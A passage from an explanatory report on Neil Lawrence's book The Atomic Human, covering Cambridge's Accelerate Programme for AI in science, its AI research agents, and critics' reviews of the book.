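The programme's own researchers work on subjects as different as string theory, medical scanning and sleep. The programme also funds other people's projects, choosing 15 from 100 applications in 2025. Grants have supported work on anti-poaching patrols, damaged sheet music and early signs of dementia. Jacob Forward, a history student who joined one of the programme's study groups, used language models to analyse in hours more than 20 million words of presidential speeches, which would have taken him ten months to read.

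These activities depend on a small engineering team with uncertain funding. The current grant cycle ends in 2026, and Montgomery and Lawrence made it a priority for the year to find money to keep the engineers.

### AI as something to spread

*Accelerating AI for science* (Lawrence and Montgomery, 2024) gives the fullest account of the programme's thinking. It starts from Robert Solow's 1987 observation that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers were slow to raise productivity because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology. Lawrence and Montgomery see the same delay in science, where astronomers and computational biologists adopted machine learning early but many other disciplines have barely begun.

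Their answer is a "diffusion engine" to spread AI from the disciplines that use it well to those that don't. The phrase comes from Andy Haldane, then chief economist at the Bank of England, who said in 2018 that Britain's diffusion engine had "seized up" and left many firms behind. The engine that Lawrence and Montgomery propose has five parts:

- exchanges between disciplines, which they call supply chains of ideas
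- open software toolkits
- training for scientists
- careful management of data
- better interfaces between people and AI

The two authors do not assume that more AI means better science. They argue that AI played little if any part in Britain's response to COVID-19, because poor data and badly designed studies produced tools that were generally unfit for clinics. They also describe a "big model paradox", in which a model captures more and more of a phenomenon until no one can understand the model. They connect this to what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt, which builds up when people rely on something without knowing why it works.

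They also summarise *AI for Science: An Emerging Agenda*, which they wrote in 2023 with Philipp Berens, Kyle Cranmer and Ulrike von Luxburg. It calls for stronger technical foundations, such as methods that separate causes from correlations. It also calls for ways to combine AI with existing scientific knowledge, and for tools that researchers can use in practice. One long-term hope is an assistant with a form of "theory of mind" that could work out a researcher's unstated goals.

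This is close to what Lawrence fears in System Zero, which infers people's private motives from their behaviour. The technical ability is similar, so the difference must be in who controls it. A researcher who asks an assistant for help knows that it is modelling her and can correct it, whereas someone scrolling through a social network usually can't.

In *The Atomic Human*, Lawrence warns that a few companies have too much power over everyone else. The paper addresses a different problem, which is that too few scientists can use AI well. The two concerns are connected by Lawrence's hope that AI will make the computer a tool for ordinary people, and no longer one mainly for software engineers, because a biologist who can build and question her own model depends less on the companies that sell them.

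### Does disease research happen where people need it?

Hongyu Zhou's study of medical research is an example of the kind of work the programme has in mind. Zhou, then a research associate in the programme, worked with Prashant Garg and Thiemo Fetzer on articles from 524 leading medical journals. They used a language model to extract from each article the disease studied, the country the data came from, the authors' institutions and the funders. They compared the amount of research with the burden of disease in 204 countries and territories, across 15 groups of diseases, from 1990 to 2021.

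According to the abstract in the 2025 report, research is twice as responsive to a country's diseases as it was in 1990, but researchers still neglect maternal and newborn conditions, nutritional diseases and many infections, relative to the harm they do. Scientists in poorer regions are also under-represented as authors, even when the data come from their own countries. Charities tend to fund neglected diseases, companies fund profitable chronic ones, and governments fall somewhere in between. After the World Health Organization reports an outbreak, research on that disease rises quickly and stays higher, especially if the disease is very deadly.

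In a post about the work, Accelerate Science (2025) put the number of papers at 300,000 and said that 43% of clinical trials take place in low- and middle-income countries, where more than four-fifths of the world's people live. The choice of journals may explain some of the imbalance, since leading journals miss much of what researchers publish locally.

At ten minutes a paper, one person would need about 25 working years to read 300,000 papers. This is an example of Lawrence's bandwidth problem, and the language model gets round it by condensing the literature into something a health minister could read over lunch. But the model then filters the evidence that reaches the minister, so somebody has to check what it extracts. The model also cannot settle whether a funder should spend more on malaria or on heart disease, because that depends on the funder's values as well as the data.

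### Tracing the link

Zhou's study fits the book well, but that doesn't show that it drew on the book. Among these programme texts, only Lawrence and Montgomery's *Accelerating AI for science* explicitly cites *The Atomic Human*. It does so once, alongside the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, for the idea that scientific knowledge is moving out of books and into software and data, which is a side point in both works. The paper does not cite the book for its arguments about bandwidth, vulnerability or the digital oligarchy.

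| Idea in the programme's texts | Source or earlier use | Link to the book |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge is moving into software and data | Kuhn and *The Atomic Human* | Explicit citation |
| Supply chains of ideas | A talk by Lawrence in 2020 | Shared author |
| Data trusts | Delacroix and Lawrence in 2019 | Shared author |
| Intellectual debt | Zittrain in 2019 | Shared author and source; the book discusses it too |
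| Diffusion engine | Haldane in 2018 | None in the documents |
| Assistants that infer unspoken goals | The 2023 agenda | Resemblance to second-guessing |

Most of these ideas are older than the book, and the journal received the paper in August 2023, ten months before Allen Lane published *The Atomic Human*. The book is therefore unlikely to have shaped the programme's founding ideas, but the two may still be connected. Lawrence had been developing the book's central argument since at least 2017, and the simplest explanation for the overlap is that he brought the same way of thinking to both.

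The annual reports offer even less evidence of the book's influence. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 report mentions the book, System Zero, information topography or human-analogue machines, although Lawrence signed both forewords and the 2024 report covers the year the book was published. The reports do discuss responsible use of AI. At a workshop in January 2025, researchers discussed how to stay rigorous when using tools that can produce false information, and whose perspectives are favoured in the training data. They called for tests suited to each discipline, clear records of decisions and more time for careful experiments. Lawrence would surely agree with these recommendations, but so would many people who haven't read his work, so they are weak evidence of the book's influence.

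*Beyond Quantification*, a 2025 paper that Lawrence and Montgomery wrote with Delacroix and twelve others, is a closer match. They argue that some professional doubts cannot be expressed as percentages, such as a doctor's uncertainty about whether to record possible domestic abuse. Lawrence had similarly argued in his December 2024 talk that the most essential parts of being human are the hardest to measure and do not show up in exam results or hospital waiting lists. The shared authorship makes a real connection plausible, even without a citation.

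Other researchers in the programme have very different views. In 2025, Soumya Banerjee, a senior research associate, had three papers at a conference on superintelligence, including one on how it might affect economies, law and health. In another paper, he draws on the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft to argue for a less human-centred approach to AI. The programme does not expect its staff to share Lawrence's opinions.

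Lawrence connects the book and the programme more readily. In his December 2024 talk, he lists the Accelerate Programme among ai@cam's responses to problems in the innovation economy. He had presented the book's ideas at a retreat for Schmidt Fellows in October 2024. The book's launch was a joint event between ai@cam and the Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy, a Cambridge research centre. The centre's notice, *Book Launch* (2024), describes Lawrence as the leader of ai@cam. This shows that he sees the programme as part of the same project as the book, but it is weaker evidence about what his colleagues think.

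### AI agents that do research

The programme's support for AI agents is a harder test of whether it shares Lawrence's insistence on human judgement. In 2024, the programme funded Boris Bolliet, a Cambridge physicist, to develop CMBAgent, which automates data analysis. One agent breaks a problem into smaller tasks and assigns each to another agent, while a controller tracks progress and starts the next task. In November 2025, the system won a competition to analyse weak lensing, the slight distortion of galaxies' images by gravity.

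Bolliet then helped to build Denario, which uses CMBAgent for its analysis and can also propose an idea, check the literature, and write and review a paper. Montgomery and Lawrence told their donor that Bolliet's system "can autonomously conduct scientific research". But *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) says the goal "is not to automate science" and calls Denario a research assistant. Its developers want it to explore many possibilities superficially so that people can study the best ones in depth. They asked experts in each field to assess its papers.

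Montgomery went further in June 2026, when she, Bolliet and eight others made the case for "AI scientists". *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) argues that institutions should govern AI as "an epistemic actor rather than a mere instrument", meaning something that takes part in producing knowledge. This view departs from Lawrence's hope, in the book, that AI will remain a tool. The essay is not a statement of the programme's policy, since most of its ten authors work outside Cambridge, but the programme's director co-wrote it.

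The essay also takes seriously the risk of unsafe self-improvement, which it lists among six problems for governance. This resembles Good's runaway, an idea that Lawrence dismisses. The essay cites Bostrom's 2014 work and quotes Alan Turing's prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Lawrence could accept the recommendation to monitor such feedback loops without accepting that they lead to a singularity, but the essay's tone clearly differs from his.

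The essay's view of human responsibility is much closer to the book's. Jimenez and colleagues expect AI to explore ideas that existing knowledge already makes possible, while people create new ways of seeing a problem, decide what matters and answer for the result. They worry about scientists "outsourcing judgment without noticing". Their claim about responsibility is safer than their claim about new ways of seeing a problem, as it is in the book, because they give no strong reason why a machine could never invent a new framework.

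Lawrence made the same demand three months earlier. In their slides, Lawrence and Lillicrap argue that people can hold a human, but not a model, directly to account for a judgement, so a named author must sign off every piece of research. They warn of "agentic debt", which builds up when people delegate work without making clear who has authority over it. Much of an organisation's judgement lies in unwritten habits, such as knowing which result to challenge or when to stop an experiment. A laboratory may lose these habits if it does not make them explicit before handing its work to agents.

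A signature is only useful if the person signing has time to check the work. Jimenez and colleagues warn that machines can already produce plausible papers faster than people can evaluate them. A scientist who needs an hour to read a paper properly can check at most about eight in a working day. An agent could review the rest and summarise them for her, advising her as Stagg advised Eisenhower. But Eisenhower could question Stagg, and Stagg had his own reputation to lose if he was wrong. To keep human judgement from becoming a formality, laboratories would have to limit what they produce to what their scientists can check, or find ways to verify results without someone reading every page.

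## How did reviewers receive the book?

Most reviewers liked Lawrence's ideas more than the way he arranged them, and both admirers and critics warned that the book was hard to follow. Reviews in the British press were generally warm. Those in two American trade magazines, which help booksellers and librarians decide what to stock, were much cooler.

### The digressions

Publishers Weekly called the book "muddled" and listed tangents on the invention of calculus, the regulation of steam engines and the way squid propel themselves. The reviewer was baffled by a chapter about a 2006 drug trial that left volunteers with debilitating side effects, and took its point to be simply that people should be wary of algorithms they don't understand. Kirkus Reviews thought Lawrence made important arguments but kept drifting away from them, and wanted a strong editor to shorten the book.

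Bryan Appleyard seems to have had trouble with the same chapter. He wrote in Engelsberg Ideas that he was just beginning to understand T-cells and cytokine storms, the violent immune reaction that the trial drug set off, when the book moved to the Battle of Kursk in 1943. The digressions irritated him "for a while", but he decided that "it all makes sense in the end" and called the book astonishing. The trial is relevant to software because a program can pass its tests and then harm people, just as the drug did after seeming safe in monkeys.

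Brian Clegg gave the book four stars. He had never seen anyone put the contrast between the brain's processing power and its narrow bandwidth better, but he found the storytelling "hugely irritating" and compared it to a James Joyce novel. He also disliked the title and suggested an analogy with the "god of the gaps", who explains only what science has not yet explained. That would change the argument, because such a god explains less as science advances, whereas the atomic human is supposed to be the piece that no machine can cut away. Clegg's analogy suits Lawrence's claims about what machines cannot do, because machines keep doing those things, but the atom better suits his claim that machines have no stake in human life.

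The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho enjoyed the quality that annoyed Clegg. In his review, *The Atomic Human by Neil Lawrence*, he praised the book's "masterful threading of topics" and found a common theme in them, that nobody can escape uncertainty. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being that knew everything about the present and could therefore predict the future. People never know that much, and Lawrence pictures their ignorance as a gremlin. In Cho's reading, intelligence, trust and the division of labour between planners and doers all develop as ways of coping with uncertainty. But Cho also warned that a moment's daydreaming would send a reader back several paragraphs, and said he would have to reread the book to grasp it fully.

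Knowing the subject probably helps readers appreciate the book. Cho had admired Lawrence's research since hearing him lecture in 2013. On Goodreads, a young professional in the field loved the book but said she had relied heavily on what she already knew about logic, probability and deep learning. Scientific training alone is not enough. In *Atomic Human – or Atomic Man?*, the physicist Athene Donald (2025) said she had learned a lot from the book but thought its recurring characters sometimes obscured more than they helped.

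Goodreads scores are similarly mixed, averaging 3.4 out of 5 across 191 ratings. Half are four or five stars, and about one in six is one or two. People who rate books online are not a fair sample of readers, but several of them said the book needed an editor, as Kirkus did.

### Lawrence's defence of his method

Lawrence answered Clegg on his website. He wasn't sure whether to take the Joyce comparison as a compliment, but he insisted that the choice and mix of stories was "very purposeful". He argued that the usual style of popular science, in which an expert tells readers how something works, best suits subjects that experts understand well, such as how stars form. He thought AI was too closely bound up with human life for anyone to easily predict where it will lead, so he wanted readers to contribute their own thinking and feel confident about getting involved. In an email interview with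 Clegg, *Neil Lawrence – Atomic Human interview* (2024), he said the book was an edited version of himself that "tempers my more polemic instincts".

A better defence of Lawrence's stories is his own theory of communication, in which a familiar story lets a writer make the most of a reader's narrow bandwidth. One Goodreads reader described the stories as a way round the locked-in problem, but got confused when Lawrence used too many at once. By the same theory, though, a story saves bandwidth only if the listener can tell why the speaker is telling it. Many of Lawrence's readers couldn't, so he needed to second-guess them better.

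Lawrence's invitation to readers is also less open than he suggests, because by calling superintelligence "hooey" he has already told them a good deal about what he expects to happen.

The Eisenhower story shows a drawback of the method. Publishers Weekly complained that Lawrence describes the D-Day decision at length but "barely develops" the comparison with AI, which leaves his claim that AI lacks judgement "somewhat nebulous". A passage that Kirkus quotes partly addresses this criticism. Eisenhower had only "the best information available", and he knew that he could be wrong and that thousands of soldiers would suffer if he was. Amazon's delivery software also acts on incomplete information, but it can't answer for a mistake. Lawrence leaves readers to work out whether by judgement he means acting on incomplete information or answering for mistakes.

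### What the admirers valued

Several reviewers welcomed Lawrence as an insider willing to play down AI. According to extracts on Lawrence's website, Fred Skulthorp in The Critic thought the book was at its best as an accessible history of computer science, and particularly enjoyed Lawrence's remark that today's AI "simply combines very large datasets and computers". In New Scientist, Alex Wilkins contrasted Lawrence and another author, Vallor, with Ray Kurzweil, and advised readers to listen to the first two rather than "succumb to fantastical visions of the future".

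Skulthorp's favourite line fairly describes how companies build AI, but it doesn't establish any limit on what AI can do, just as saying that a brain simply combines cells and chemicals is accurate but doesn't establish any limit on what a brain can do.

The other reviews were shorter or more general. Andrew Robinson called the book "demanding but fascinating" in Nature. John Thornhill chose it as one of the Financial Times' summer books of 2024 and found it clear-eyed about what machines can and cannot do. In The Wall Street Journal, Michael Luca accepted that nobody will stop the spread of AI but thought that people who understood both AI and themselves could still shape its effects.

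Stuart Jeffries was more enthusiastic. In The Spectator's *AI is both liberating and enslaving us* (2024), he ranked the book among the best yet on AI's dangers and benefits. He began with one of its examples, the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's software assumed that the bicycle was travelling along the road and steered into her while trying to avoid it. Lawrence argues that a human driver would have slowed down, because people respond to uncertainty by delaying. But the car had a human supervisor in the driver's seat, who was watching a talent show on her phone. The case is therefore also a warning about Lawrence's own remedy, human supervision, which works only if the supervisor is paying attention.

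Jeffries also misread the central argument. He wrote that people are "glacially slow in thinking terms compared to AI", which is nearly the opposite of Lawrence's view that only their communication is slow. Appleyard exaggerated how much computers share when he wrote that two of them immediately know everything about each other when they meet. They exchange only what somebody has programmed them to exchange. Reviewers write quickly and are partly to blame for these errors, but the fact that two experienced critics who loved the book garbled its main idea suggests that the book is partly to blame too.

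Neither Appleyard nor Jeffries was confident that people would take Lawrence's advice. Appleyard agreed that people must keep machines as their servants but saw "no limit to human folly". Jeffries, like Clegg, complained that Lawrence does not explain how to do this. Norman Lewis also found the book engaging, though he rejected its idea that limits define human beings.

### The Terminator and the missing women

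Adam Rutherford, a geneticist and broadcaster, reviewed the book for the Guardian. In the extract on Penguin's page for the paperback, he praises its "novel insight" into what intelligence is and its "admirable central humanist message" that people are irreplaceable. He also complained about Lawrence's use of the Terminator at the start and about whose stories Lawrence tells.

Donald quotes the second complaint at length. In a single chapter, Rutherford found Newton, Churchill, Hawking, Blake, Michelangelo, Lewis Carroll, Bertrand Russell and Elon Musk. He then counted 15 named women in the index of the 448-page book, or 16 including the goddess Hera, while Winnie-the-Pooh gets 17 mentions.

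Lawrence replied to both points. He called the review "slightly odd" because Rutherford, too, mentions the Terminator in his first line. He thinks they agree that the image is unhelpful, and says he introduces it so that he can later explain why people keep using it. His complaint about Rutherford's first line is weak, since a reviewer can hardly criticise an image without mentioning it. His reason for introducing the image is reasonable, but the familiar picture settles in readers' minds before they reach the explanation.

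Lawrence largely accepted the criticism about diversity. He was sure Rutherford was right that he could have done better, and he accepted some blame for a slightly misleading line in the press release, which he had approved and thought had provoked Rutherford. But he felt that scanning the index was not a fair way to judge the book. An index shows how many people an author names, not how much their ideas matter to the argument. According to a long Goodreads review, for example, the final chapter draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's lectures about trust. Even so, 15 is a very small number for a book that ranges from ancient Greece to Amazon.

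Donald supports Rutherford's criticism. Although she has written a great deal about women in science, she had not noticed the imbalance until she read his review. She suggested that Lawrence could have included Ada Lovelace, Grace Hopper or Hedy Lamarr, the film star who helped to develop frequency hopping, which switches a radio signal rapidly between frequencies. She knows Lawrence a little and believes he would look for more women if he wrote the book again. His choice of people matters more here than it would in a history of computing, because he is trying to describe something that all people share.

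### Is Lawrence an optimist?

Publishers Weekly also accused Lawrence of equivocating so much that "it's hard to tell where he stands". It noted that he calls himself "an optimist about AI" but attacks technology companies for "deploying software systems that cannot be controlled".

These statements are compatible, just as a doctor can welcome a new drug and distrust the company that sells it. Ethics Unwrapped lists four of Lawrence's worries. Three are mainly about companies: that they harvest personal data, keep most of the profits and do not understand their own systems. The fourth, that generative AI can manipulate people in new ways, is as much about the technology as about its owners.

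Lawrence's views on how ordinary people will use AI are harder to reconcile. He hopes that AI will make computers a tool for everyone, but The Spectator quotes him warning that AI is "empowering people at all scales to write bad programs", and that this is creating the conditions for 10,000 scandals like the Post Office's. He also fears that professionals will lose their skills if models do 80% of their work. Both dangers would remain even if AI companies were honest. Lawrence can still be an optimist if he thinks people will learn to check what they build, but then he is optimistic about people as much as about AI.

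Reviewers came away with different impressions. Thornhill's summary was "Ignore the doomsayers", while Jeffries found the implications "terrifying to contemplate". Clegg inferred that Lawrence's rule against leaving life-changing decisions to AI "probably includes not allowing it to drive cars". When Clegg asked him, Lawrence said that motorways "would seem ideal for deployment already" and that he worried more about busy city streets, where cars mix with cyclists and pedestrians.

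Clegg also asked whether anyone could realistically enforce human supervision. "Likely not fully," Lawrence replied, but he pointed out that European data-protection law is already meant to ensure that people either make consequential decisions or can get an explanation of them. His views are consistent enough, but Publishers Weekly was right that he could have made them easier to find.

### Whose praise gets quoted

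The book's publishers quote its reception selectively. Penguin shortens Robinson's "demanding but fascinating debut book" to "fascinating debut book" and leaves out Rutherford's complaints. Hachette's American page has seven endorsements but neither of the trade reviews. One of the seven, from Matthew Syed's Sunday Times column, summarises the book's conclusion without giving an opinion of it. Two others come from people with professional links to Lawrence. Diane Coyle is a fellow Cambridge professor, and Jean Innes was chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, where Lawrence was a senior fellow. Their praise may well be sincere, but it is not independent in the way a review is.

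Lawrence's own page is fairer. It includes part of Lewis's attack as well as the replies to Rutherford and Clegg. But it omits the reviews in Publishers Weekly and Kirkus, even though it lists a Publishers Weekly feature that recommends new books about AI.

Published responses from people who worry about catastrophic AI risk are hard to find, although Lawrence dismisses one of their central ideas. In December 2025, a Goodreads reader was "stunned to hear that there is no existential risk to AI" and objected that Lawrence offers analogies with older technologies instead of considering how powerful AI might become. Most of the newspaper and magazine reviews date from 2024, so the reviewers were judging his dismissal against much weaker systems than today's. Later assessments did not re-examine it. Donald wrote about style and women, and Ethics Unwrapped reported his case against superintelligence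 without testing it, concluding that the book was "unlikely to settle many of the factual questions" about AI's promises and perils.
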